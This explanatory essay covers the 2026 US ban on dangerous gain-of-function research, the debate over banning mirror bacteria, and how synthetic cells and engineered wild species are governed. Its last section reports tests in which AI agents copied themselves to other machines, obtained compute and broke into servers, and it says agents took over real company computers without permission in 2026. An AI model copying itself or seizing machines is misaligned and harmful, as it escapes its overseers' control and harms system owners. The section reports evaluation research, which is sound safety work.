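NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the agency's director, calls the new policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research, or DGOF. The prohibition applies to federal money. The text, U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), defines DGOF by seven outcomes:

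1. making a biological agent more harmful;
2. disrupting a useful immune response to it, or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread deliberately;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
7. recreating an agent that is extinct or that people have eradicated.

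A footnote to the first outcome includes creating mirror organisms, which some scientists fear could threaten all other life. Nobody has made one, so here the government has acted before the experiment, as Berg's committee did in 1974.

Research counts as DGOF if it "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of these outcomes. This covers a scientist who tries to make a virus more transmissible and fails, as well as one who does so by accident. The research must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences", meaning serious harms to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment, such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. These consequences can include the harm done by publishing dangerous information.

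**Potential DGOF** is a separate class for research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes and to serious harm. Experts must expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", so a result that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. An agency may fund this research if a review body first confirms that it does not amount to DGOF. The line between research that an agency may fund and research that it may not depends on the phrase "substantial risk", which the policy never defines, so the review body will have to decide case by case.

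Some experiments are easy to classify. The 2011 ferret researchers wanted H5N1 to spread between mammals, and rebuilding the 1918 influenza virus recreates an extinct agent. It is harder to classify an experiment that breeds drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to find out how a drug fails. The third outcome clearly applies, but whether the bacteria could cause serious harm to society depends on how likely they are to escape, how fast they would spread and which other drugs would still work.

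Under the 1974 deferral list, researchers did not have to make this kind of forecast. The 2026 policy deliberately moved away from lists of pathogens. A list is clear, but it omits pathogens nobody thought to include, and an unfamiliar bat virus may be more dangerous than a familiar one. The drawback of covering every pathogen is that two competent scientists can disagree about whether an experiment is forbidden.

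According to another footnote, some of the research will help to produce vaccines and treatments, and this benefit "should be weighed" against the possible harm. This adds to the uncertainty because a reader could take it to mean that a large enough benefit makes an experiment permissible, although the policy's table simply marks DGOF as prohibited.

The 2026 ban has no equivalent of Asilomar's graded containment. Scientists doing potential DGOF research must have a plan for reducing its risks. The plan must change the experiments so that no DGOF takes place, and moving them to a more secure laboratory is not enough.

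The ban does not cover research done only on computers, even if scientists use software to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign person or institution on the government's list of concern takes part. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make or modify what the software has designed. The White House science office is to convene a group to follow developments where biology and AI meet.

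### How the government means to enforce it

Before applying for federal money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF. An official at the scientist's institution certifies the application. If the project may fall into either class, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts compare its risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the statement and can identify problems the scientist missed.

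If the agency is considering funding a potential DGOF project, a single government-wide body reviews the project. The body's members are to include specialists in biology, medicine, security, law enforcement and ethics. They should normally give their recommendation within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security. Under the earlier system, a project reached the reviewers only if NIH referred it, and nobody regularly checked the projects that NIH did not refer.

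The review body may audit up to 25% of all negative statements each year, in which scientists say that a project is not DGOF or potential DGOF. If it audited 25% at random every year, a scientist who made one false statement a year would have about a 24% chance of avoiding an audit for five years. But the policy sets no minimum, so the deterrent will depend on how many audits the body has the staff and the will to carry out.

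Scientists must also keep monitoring their work after they receive funding. If the work may meet the definition of DGOF, they have to stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. This rule addresses a weakness of any advance review, which is that an experiment can produce something nobody predicted.

A scientist or institution that breaches the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Funding contracts will also make compliance a condition of payment, so anyone who falsely certifies compliance can be sued under the law against defrauding the government. The penalties extend to scientists who fail to recognise DGOF that arises unexpectedly. This gives scientists a reason to report doubtful cases and universities a reason to discourage research that might count as DGOF.

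None of this makes DGOF research illegal. The policy's first footnote states that "additional statutory action is required" to stop everyone in the United States from doing it, and that a government working group will look into private funding. The Congressional Research Service notes that privately funded research mostly falls outside federal rules. The main exception is a programme that controls who may hold, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins.

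Institutions that take federal life sciences money must check all their research for DGOF, whoever pays for it, and report what they find every year. The policy only encourages them to stop any DGOF research that is privately funded. A company with no federal money has no duty to report, although ignoring the policy could count against it if it later applies for a grant or contract. Genentech was in much the same position in the 1970s.

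### What had happened by December 2026

The policy gave funding agencies until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue detailed guidance. Universities and other institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees and rules.

The government appears to have missed the second deadline too. On 24 November, a week after that deadline, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the policy as a future change and told them to watch for guidance. In early December ASPR had no reviews to list under the new policy. It announced only that a federally funded research centre would run the review body, with details to come.

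The delay matters because, under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already identified as potential DGOF stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place. The new policy would allow many of these projects if reviewers found them acceptable, but there was no sign that anyone had begun reviewing them. The suspension began as a temporary measure in June 2025. About 17 months later it was still in force and was stopping more research than the permanent ban would.

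### Did the restrictions do more harm than good?

Virologists who oppose the restrictions argue that these experiments help people prepare for outbreaks. The ferret experiments revealed which mutations might let H5N1 spread through the air between people. The virus has since spread among American dairy cattle, and GAO counts 41 human cases linked to dairy herds between 2024 and December 2025. Researchers can better check samples for mutations that might help the virus spread among people if they already know which ones to look for. One report that GAO reviewed found that some of this knowledge was impossible to obtain any other way.

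The American Society for Microbiology said the 2026 policy would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats", according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Infectious disease and biosafety experts made a similar argument in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told Huxiu's source that the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all research related to infectious disease.

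Opponents of the experiments reply that the practical benefits are hard to find. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed agreed that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of the seven called the advances incremental. Only four thought it had helped lead to vaccines or treatments. One of them cited researchers quickly producing the COVID-19 virus in cell culture to test a vaccine. One of the four who disagreed argued that companies develop vaccines against threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a laboratory-made strain will ever appear there.

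Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a benefit. GAO's definition of the research included any change that could make a microorganism more dangerous to people, so it covered experiments on vaccines that spread by themselves among wild animals as well as the ferret work. A scientist thinking of such a broad category can easily point to useful results. On the narrower question of whether making a bird virus airborne led directly to an approved vaccine, two of the sources GAO reviewed say that earlier experiments on bird influenza and bat coronaviruses had no such immediate result.

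The evidence of danger is also incomplete. GAO found broad agreement that an accident or theft could be disastrous, but none of its sources identified an outbreak that definitely came from this research. One of the eight experts was convinced that gain-of-function research caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Another thought that a laboratory accident was possible but that a natural origin was also plausible.

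A lack of known accidents would be weak evidence of safety in any case, because the field is so small. Suppose that 20 projects ran for ten years and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic. There would be about an 82% chance of no pandemic in that decade, even though most people would consider the risk far too high, given the millions who might die.

The harm to surveillance and vaccine work is equally hard to measure. During the 2014 pause, NIH exempted some of the research most closely tied to drugs and vaccines, and the two projects that went through review were eventually funded. The 2025 suspension gives the virologists a better case. It stopped ten times as many projects as had gone through the earlier review, and if about half were on tuberculosis, many had little to do with the danger of a new pandemic.

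Critics of the older rules were probably right that too few projects received serious scrutiny. A broader definition was one remedy, but the change most likely to help was having independent reviewers check a sample of the projects that scientists and agencies had declared safe. The government introduced the broader definition first, through the suspension, and more than a year later it still had no reviewers to separate dangerous projects from harmless ones.

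Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, he cautiously welcomed the 2025 order, while other scientists told *Science* that its wording was vague and too broad. By the summer of 2026, he thought the possible ways of applying the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Both outcomes are plausible, because a lenient review body could decide that a ferret experiment's benefits outweighed its risks, and a strict one could keep most of the tuberculosis projects closed.

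## Why is mirror life renounced while other synthetic cells are pursued?

The US funding ban of July 2026 covers the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made. Many of the biologists who oppose ever making one are working on other synthetic cells, which are assembled from parts in the laboratory or run by a synthesised genome. They treat the two differently because reversing the handedness of a bacterium's molecules might remove most of what keeps bacteria in check.

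### What handedness would change

Many molecules exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Both forms have the same atoms joined in the same order, but neither can be rotated to match the other. Chemists call this property chirality. It matters in living things because their molecules work by fitting together, and a molecule that fits one form may not fit the other. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025), in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”*, give the example of ibuprofen, where only one of the two forms relieves pain and inflammation.

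All known life uses right-handed building blocks for its DNA and RNA and left-handed ones for its proteins. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Its parts would still fit one another, so on its own it would work just like the ordinary bacterium it was modelled on. Evolution could not produce one, because evolution works in small steps and every molecule would have to switch at once.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, starts with the immune system. The body detects bacteria with receptors that are chiral and may not bind to mirror molecules. Immune cells then cut up the bacterium's proteins and display the pieces, which helps the body produce antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably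 lead to antibodies.

Bacteria constantly leak into the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply in the tissues without being specially adapted to their host, so Adamala and colleagues fear that one strain could infect people as well as many other animals and plants.

Outside the body, viruses and predators kill huge numbers of bacteria. A virus that infects a bacterium needs the bacterium's machinery to read its genes, and mirror machinery could not read them. Amoebae and other predators might not recognise mirror bacteria as food. Most antibiotics also have to fit their targets, so they might not work on mirror bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) lists a few exceptions, which are drugs that are symmetrical or contain both mirror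 forms.

Food is the obvious obstacle for a mirror bacterium, because it could not digest many of the sugars and proteins around it. But *E. coli* and many other bacteria can grow on symmetrical nutrients, and some species need only carbon dioxide and other simple chemicals. Adamala and colleagues add that genetic engineers could enable a mirror bacterium to eat ordinary glucose.

A calculation with invented figures shows how these effects combine. Suppose the number of ordinary bacteria in a patch of soil is steady. Each division makes two cells, so on average 50 of every 100 cells die before dividing, and the reproduction number (R) is 1. Suppose viruses and predators kill 20 of those 50. A mirror version that escaped them would lose only 30 cells in 100, and the other 70 would divide into 140, making R 1.4. But if a lack of food killed another 20 cells, R would be back at 1. Nobody has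 the real figures, and much of the scientific dispute is about whether the lack of enemies would outweigh the lack of food.

### How mirror cells lost their supporters

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Northern Virginia choosing ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, said that everybody there thought the idea was cool (Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). The participants hoped to learn how cells work and how life began, and to use mirror bacteria to make drugs that the body would not break down.

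NSF awarded $4 million that year to a team that proposed to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese, German and European Union funders supported related work. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota shared the NSF grant and was later first author of the warning in *Science*. She told Zimmer (2024) that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life".

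Chemists had pointed out the danger as early as 1992, when a team made the first mirror protein. They wrote that mirror organisms "would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life". Few biologists took this seriously, because a whole mirror cell seemed remote. Glass recalls that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. The biologists there did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, and chemists were unaware of the biologists' progress in building cells.

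The doubts about mirror life came from people outside the field. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a funder interested in catastrophic risks, began funding biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Esvelt grew worried about mirror life, and in February 2022 he explained why to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman then took the problem to ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists, and none could reassure him.

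Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of scientists tried to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because the immune system can make antibodies against almost any shape. He changed his mind when he saw how many of the steps before antibody production depend on molecular handedness. Glass said he began to feel ill as he realised where his work of the past 20 years might lead.

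Biologists who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign, so the group's members were not a random sample of the field. But several signers gave up research they had wanted to do, as Boyer and Cohen had in 1974, so self-interest does not explain their warning. Adamala wrote in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* (Issues in Science and Technology) that scientific self-regulation had worked in this case, because researchers found the danger and stopped in time. But she thought they had also been lucky, and that "relying on luck should not be standard procedure".

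### Why the 38 scientists rejected containment

At Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed to resume most of their work behind physical and biological barriers. Adamala and colleagues concluded that mirror organisms should not exist even behind such barriers. Engineers could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient not found in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to live without it, or someone might make a mistake. Laboratories with strict physical precautions still have accidents.

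Their other reason, which would hold even if the barriers were perfect, is that once a safe mirror bacterium existed, someone could fairly easily remove its safeguards or repeat the published method without them. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s only had to prevent accidents, whereas a mirror bacterium would also have to withstand deliberate misuse.

The group also did not expect to be able to stop an outbreak. They considered mirror antibiotics, resistant crops, and mirror viruses that would attack mirror bacteria. These might protect some people and fields, but nobody could spread them through all the forests, soils and seas that mirror bacteria might reach.

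The paper recommends banning research aimed at making mirror bacteria and that funders refuse to pay for it. It also proposes preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell, and considering whether to monitor sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA. It asks for no new limits on making other mirror molecules and says that much research on ordinary synthetic cells "should continue".

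The proposal applies "unless compelling evidence emerges" that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, so it is a moratorium with a condition for ending it. Scientists would find that condition hard to meet, because the most informative experiment would be to make a mirror bacterium and see what happens. They can test mirror molecules on immune cells, and the results could weaken the case that mirror life is dangerous, but they cannot test a whole ecosystem this way.

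### Who has promised what

The warning won support quickly. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety reviewed the analysis in 2025 and backed its main findings. At Asilomar's fiftieth-anniversary meeting that February, some participants signed an appeal that nobody create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that the risks were not severe. Scientists also met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester.

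International bodies and the American research institute RAND followed with non-binding documents in 2026. In February, WHO wrote that mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm and offered few foreseeable benefits, but it did not call for a ban. In March, *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, suggested a global forum to agree on "red lines" before anyone could make a mirror organism. In July, RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommended that the United States promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so.

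UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a group of independent experts, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. Ornes attributes the recommendation to UNESCO itself, but the committee's advice does not commit UNESCO's member states. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, told a workshop in September 2025 that nothing existed to enforce such a moratorium, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In February 2026, Ireland saw no sign of a moratorium. In July 2026, Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, was still arguing for one.

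Some funders have made firmer promises. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has announced that it will not fund research leading to a mirror microorganism. In November 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy, another American organisation, published *Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms*. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that someone might misuse. The American ban applies to federal money, whoever receives it.

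*Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) warns that if only a few funders refuse to support mirror life, researchers could turn to others. Most experts expect mirror bacteria to take ten years or more, but the paper estimates that a concerted effort costing $500 million to $1 billion might produce them sooner. NSF's 2019 grant was less than 1% of that amount. Few funders could pay that much, so promises not to fund the work would matter far more from the largest governments than from foundations.

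It is hard to tell how well any of these promises work, because they have stopped almost nothing so far. Cuéllar and colleagues know of no researchers now trying to make mirror bacteria, and nobody can yet make them. In 1974, by contrast, scientists put off experiments that they could have done the next week.

### Scientists who doubt the danger

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects mirror bacteria to survive poorly because they would compete badly for food. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that the proposal was like banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. He later told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

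His argument about food is strong for the first mirror bacterium anyone might make, which would probably be feeble, but weaker for later ones. Genetic engineers could give those new ways to feed, and a person who wanted to cause harm would choose a hardy species. Esvelt thinks the main uncertainty is which mirror bacterium would do the most damage.

Other critics doubt that immune systems would fail to detect mirror bacteria. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (BBC Science Focus, 2026), David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. Some researchers also point to glycans, sugar chains on cell surfaces. Glycans occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, including on pathogens, and immune systems can recognise both.

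Perrin also thinks that several common antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria and that chemists could easily make mirror versions of the rest, but computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience suggest that few existing antibiotics would work. Mirror antibiotics may well be possible, but the WHO doubts that anyone could make and distribute enough of them quickly, and they would not protect wild plants and animals.

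Fady's centre is offering grants for experiments on these questions that do not bring a mirror cell closer. Fady thinks that checking whether the immune system detects mirror molecules "shouldn't be hard" for a laboratory with funding. If immune systems coped well, there would be much less reason to fear lethal infections, although mirror bacteria might still spread through soil and water.

Opinion among other professionals is less settled than the official statements suggest. In October 2025 Gillum and colleagues polled a workshop of about 125 people, including biosafety officers, life scientists, ethicists and congressional staff. Creating mirror life was rated "very" or "extremely" risky by 34% and "moderately" risky by 27%, while 36% said they did not know. Only 27% wanted a prohibition at this stage on research explicitly aimed at making mirror organisms, while 31% opposed one and 42%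 were unsure.

Even so, Gillum and colleagues report a consensus at the workshop that efforts to create such organisms should not proceed. Some participants may have wanted scientists to refrain without wanting a law against it. Participants agreed most clearly on starting early, with 80% thinking that governments should already be considering regulation.

Some critics worry more about losing mirror molecules than about losing mirror bacteria. The body breaks mirror molecules down slowly, so they could make long-lasting drugs. Gillum and colleagues mention one in trials for anaemia and another for glioblastoma, a brain cancer. Ellington fears that governments will respond to the warning by restricting work on such molecules. The British government's science advice note *Mirror life* (2025) similarly says that banning everything people call mirror life could end beneficial research.

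Adamala and colleagues want this work to continue, and Glass told Scientific American that he saw "absolutely no reason" to prohibit it. It is still reasonable to fear that restrictions will be too broad, because regulators have made that mistake before. Charo told the National Academies workshop that early bans on human cloning often defined cloning so badly that they covered harmless laboratory work. The American suspension of gain-of-function research in 2025 also stopped about 20 projects on tuberculosis.

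### Where to draw the line

Sebastian Oehm, who signed the 2024 warning, says that making mirror life would take "both the ingredients and the recipe". The ingredients are mirror versions of everything a cell needs, and the recipe is a method for assembling a living cell from parts. Scientists have neither yet, but they are working on both for other reasons. Any rule therefore has to specify which ingredients are too close to the finished organism.

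Most of the argument concerns the ribosome, the structure that assembles proteins from a cell's genetic instructions. It consists of more than 50 proteins folded together with long strands of RNA. Chemists now build mirror proteins without a ribosome, which is inefficient. A working mirror ribosome could make mirror proteins from mirror genetic instructions, including the proteins needed for more ribosomes.

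Adamala thinks the path from a mirror ribosome to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward, so she would stop before making the ribosome. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, disagrees. He sees what Ornes calls a "foundational gap" between a mirror ribosome and a living organism, and thinks the ribosome could produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can.

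Ellington had doubts about the danger, but at the National Academies workshop he still suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Biologists already make proteins in a test tube using a mixture of purified parts called a PURE system. Ellington worried that a mirror version might become able to make all its own parts, and that someone could then enclose it in a membrane. Another participant, the chemist Joel Schneider, thought that large technical hurdles might remain even then.

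| Where the line could fall | Useful work it would stop | What someone would still need to make a mirror cell |
|---|---|---|
| The mirror cell itself | Very little | Nothing beyond the last step |
| A full mirror genome or set of proteins | Little that anyone has identified | A way to assemble the parts into a living cell |
| A mirror ribosome | Possibly cheaper drugs and research materials | A genome, most other parts and a way to assemble them |
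| All large mirror molecules | Promising drugs and research tools | Almost everything |

A rule against making a mirror cell is the easiest to agree on, and Fady calls it uncontroversial as a first step. But legitimate scientists could do nearly all the work without breaking it, leaving only the last step to someone who ignored the rule. Oehm warns against drawing a line "just before the final bad outcome", because even a small breach would be a disaster.

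A RAND scientist who replied in *Issues in Science and Technology* wants a wide "firebreak" instead. He argues that people who want to cause mass death cannot do decades of costly basic research by themselves, so the best way to stop them is to avoid doing that research for them. He accepts that this might mean giving up some useful science.

There is less reason to cross either of the first two lines when mirror molecules can be made in other ways. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago, told Harvard Magazine in *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that improvements in chemical synthesis had made mirror cells unnecessary as a source of these molecules. This argument is weaker for the mirror ribosome. Chemists can make many mirror proteins without one, but a mirror ribosome might make it much cheaper to produce large proteins in large amounts. Fady would rather nobody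 made a mirror ribosome, though he could accept one if nobody ever put it into a cell. That condition would be hard to enforce once other laboratories had the method.

### A fixed line or a series of reviews

Gillum and colleagues propose that work on mirror molecules continue under existing rules, while attempts to make mirror organisms face strict scrutiny or a ban. Mirror ribosomes, partial systems for making proteins and simple artificial cells would fall between these in a "yellow zone" with "evidence gates", which are scientific milestones, defined in advance, that trigger a review before the work goes further. This would tie restrictions to evidence and avoid stopping useful research on a guess.

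In *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025) agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but they want a procedure for deciding which precursor technologies to allow.

Kalra and colleagues doubt that adaptive governance, which adjusts the rules as a technology develops, can protect against mirror life. They expect few reliable warning signs, and containment and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They therefore want preventive measures in place beforehand, including treaties and legislation that take years to prepare.

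Both proposals would restrict the mirror organism itself early, so they conflict less than they seem to. They differ over intermediate work, such as making a mirror ribosome. Which approach is better depends on how much work separates a mirror ribosome from a mirror cell, which nobody knows. A one-year review would leave plenty of time to stop if that work takes ten years, but it may finish too late if the work takes only one, particularly if other laboratories are doing it too.

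A gate would also give more protection if the review came before the decisive experiment. Once someone has made a mirror ribosome, a review cannot undo the discovery of the method, just as the advisers who reviewed the ferret influenza papers in 2011 could not undo the experiments. Even an early review would bind only laboratories that follow the rules, a weakness the firebreak is meant to address.

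Charo argued at the National Academies workshop that a moratorium needs criteria for deciding when to end it. Her example was a 2015 international summit on human genome editing, whose organisers advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus". They never defined this consensus, so in her view they had really called for a prohibition.

The call to renounce mirror life is open to the same criticism as the moratorium on genome editing, since nobody has specified what evidence would be compelling enough to end it. But we would lose much less from an endless moratorium on mirror life than from one on genome editing, which could prevent inherited disease. Hardly anyone can name something that only a mirror bacterium could do.

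### Ordinary synthetic cells

In May 2010 scientists at the Venter Institute announced the first cell with a fully synthetic genome. They had chemically synthesised a slightly altered copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and put it into a cell of a related species. The cell then multiplied under the control of the new genome.

The same month, at a scientific meeting of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity, a delegate from the Philippines called for no release of synthetic life into the environment until all countries had taken part in a thorough assessment, as IPS reported in *U.N. Body Urges Caution on Synthetic Bacteria, Geoengineering* (2010). The campaign organisation ETC Group wanted a moratorium, and one of its staff told IPS that the world already had a "de facto" one. But the Philippine proposal covered only release, so laboratories could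 have gone on making synthetic cells.

President Obama asked his bioethics commission to examine synthetic biology. In December 2010 the commission rejected a moratorium and recommended "prudent vigilance," in which research continues while the government keeps assessing its risks and benefits and adds restrictions if the evidence calls for them. The commission saw no need for new regulations at that point. It noted that the Venter team had relied on an existing cell and had not created life from scratch.

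In 2016 scientists at the institute produced a much simpler bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any known natural organism that can grow on its own in the laboratory. They did not know the function of 149 of the genes, about a third of the total, although the cell needed most of those 149 to live or to grow at a reasonable speed.

Other scientists are trying to build a cell entirely from non-living parts. BBC Science Focus reported in July 2026 that they had not yet combined their work into a living cell that could copy itself. According to Oehm, nobody had found a way to make a synthetic ribosome, of either handedness, that worked well enough for a cell.

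The argument for vigilance is that these cells have ordinary handedness, so immune systems can recognise them, viruses and predators can attack them, and doctors have antibiotics developed for similar bacteria. A synthetic cell could still be dangerous if someone gave it the genes of a serious pathogen, but the existing rules on pathogens would then apply. If an assessment were wrong, officials would have a reasonable chance of correcting the mistake.

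Research on ordinary synthetic cells also carries an indirect risk, because it would supply the method for making a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues expect that a method for building an ordinary bacterium from synthetic parts would work equally well with mirror parts. They chose to restrict full sets of mirror genes and proteins rather than the method. This seems the better choice, because those sets have few other uses and the method has many. But as the method becomes more complete, preventing a mirror cell depends more on controlling the mirror parts.

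### Engineered wild species

A vote in October 2025 helps show how much irreversibility matters on its own. Members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which include governments and conservation groups, voted on a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. Some of these species could carry a gene drive, which spreads a genetic change through a population. For instance, researchers hope to use one to make mosquitoes resistant to the malaria parasite.

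The draft in IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems* (2025) describes this kind of engineering as irreversible. It would have had members consider only products without engineered wild organisms that can reproduce and spread in nature. The restriction would have lasted until a future congress voted to end it. Contained research could have continued.

The motion failed (IUCN, 2025), by one vote according to GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering. Members instead adopted a policy of judging each use of synthetic biology separately and with precaution. IUCN describes the policy as neither supporting nor opposing the technology, and the accompanying resolution calls for additional safeguards on releases. Revive & Restore, which favours genetic tools in conservation, reported in its statement *Innovation Wins* (2025) that 88% voted for the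 policy.

### What separates the cases

| | Mirror bacteria | Ordinary synthetic cells | Engineered wild species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benefit | Making mirror molecules | Basic science and new ways to make drugs | Conservation and disease control |
| Substitutes | Chemical synthesis | Few for learning how to build a cell | Existing methods, which often fall short |
| Reversing a release | Probably impossible | Often possible | Very hard if a gene drive spreads |
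| Stage reached | No organism | Synthetic genomes since 2010, no cell from parts | Engineered organisms already exist |

Both engineered wild species and mirror bacteria raise fears of irreversible harm. IUCN's members split almost evenly over engineered wild species, while the biologists who made and studied mirror molecules were much closer to agreement about mirror bacteria. The two groups are too different to compare exactly, but the most likely explanation is a difference in the benefits at stake. Conservationists who vote against gene drives may be giving up a way to save a species from an introduced predator or disease, whereas chemists who give up mirror bacteria can still make mirror drugs.

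People can still have reasons to make mirror life even though its benefits are low. Kalra and colleagues expect that some people might pursue it because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the risks or want a weapon. Szostak mentions a more ordinary motive, that scientists like a challenge and learn a great deal from attempting hard things.

Renouncing mirror life is also easier because it is still a distant prospect, so no company sells it, no laboratory depends on it and no army has it. Renouncing it will get harder as chemists make larger mirror molecules and biologists learn to build cells. The 2024 paper estimated that mirror life was at least a decade away, and WHO gave the same estimate 14 months later, in February 2026. Other estimates are as long as 30 years. Cuéllar and colleagues think that advances in AI might make it possible sooner.

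## Can AI agents already copy themselves and obtain computing power?

Nobody can yet make a mirror bacterium, but AI agents that copy themselves already exist in laboratories. In tests since 2025, agents have installed working copies of themselves on other machines. In 2026, agents also took over computers belonging to real companies, without anyone's permission. In most of the tests, researchers told the agents to make copies, so the results measure ability. There is much less evidence on whether agents would copy themselves unprompted.

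### Copying to a machine within reach

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 models in the same simple harness (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). They told each agent to copy itself to another machine, gave it access to that machine and left it to work out how. The agent had to transfer its weights and code, install any missing software, and start both the model and the harness. An attempt succeeded only if the copy answered requests and could keep running without the original.

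Eleven of the 32 managed this at least once in ten attempts. The success rate rose from 10% to 70% as models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time, so some of the other 21 may also have had the ability.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had recently reached more reassuring conclusions about stronger models, which completed only a few of the tasks involved in replication. Pan and colleagues suspected that the harness explained the different results, since the companies had published few details of theirs. The task may also have mattered, because an agent that runs on open weights and has access to a second machine does not have to get its weights out of a company or find somewhere to run them.

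### Testing the steps separately

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to cover those missing steps. They test whether an agent can obtain weights and compute, install itself on that compute and stay there. In one task the agent has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy machine time from a cloud company.

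Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20. But the scoring counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked, so a model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would score 52%.

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

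The 60% score does not measure how often a model could complete the whole process. An agent that had to get through four stages in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, would finish only 13% of the time. The best models did well at obtaining money and compute, but worse at installing themselves and keeping their access. AISI had also simplified the tasks, and it thought models were unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

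### Breaking in and installing a copy

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research published tests that combined several of these steps. Their agents had to break into a prepared server, take control of it and install a working copy there. The open-weight models, all from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied their own weights. Claude and GPT models could not do that because they run on their companies' servers, so they installed the largest Qwen model instead.

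| Model | Weights it copied | Attempts it refused | Working copies in the other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 62% | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 4% | 0 of 25 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 0% | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 19% | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 14% | 6 of 37 (16%) |
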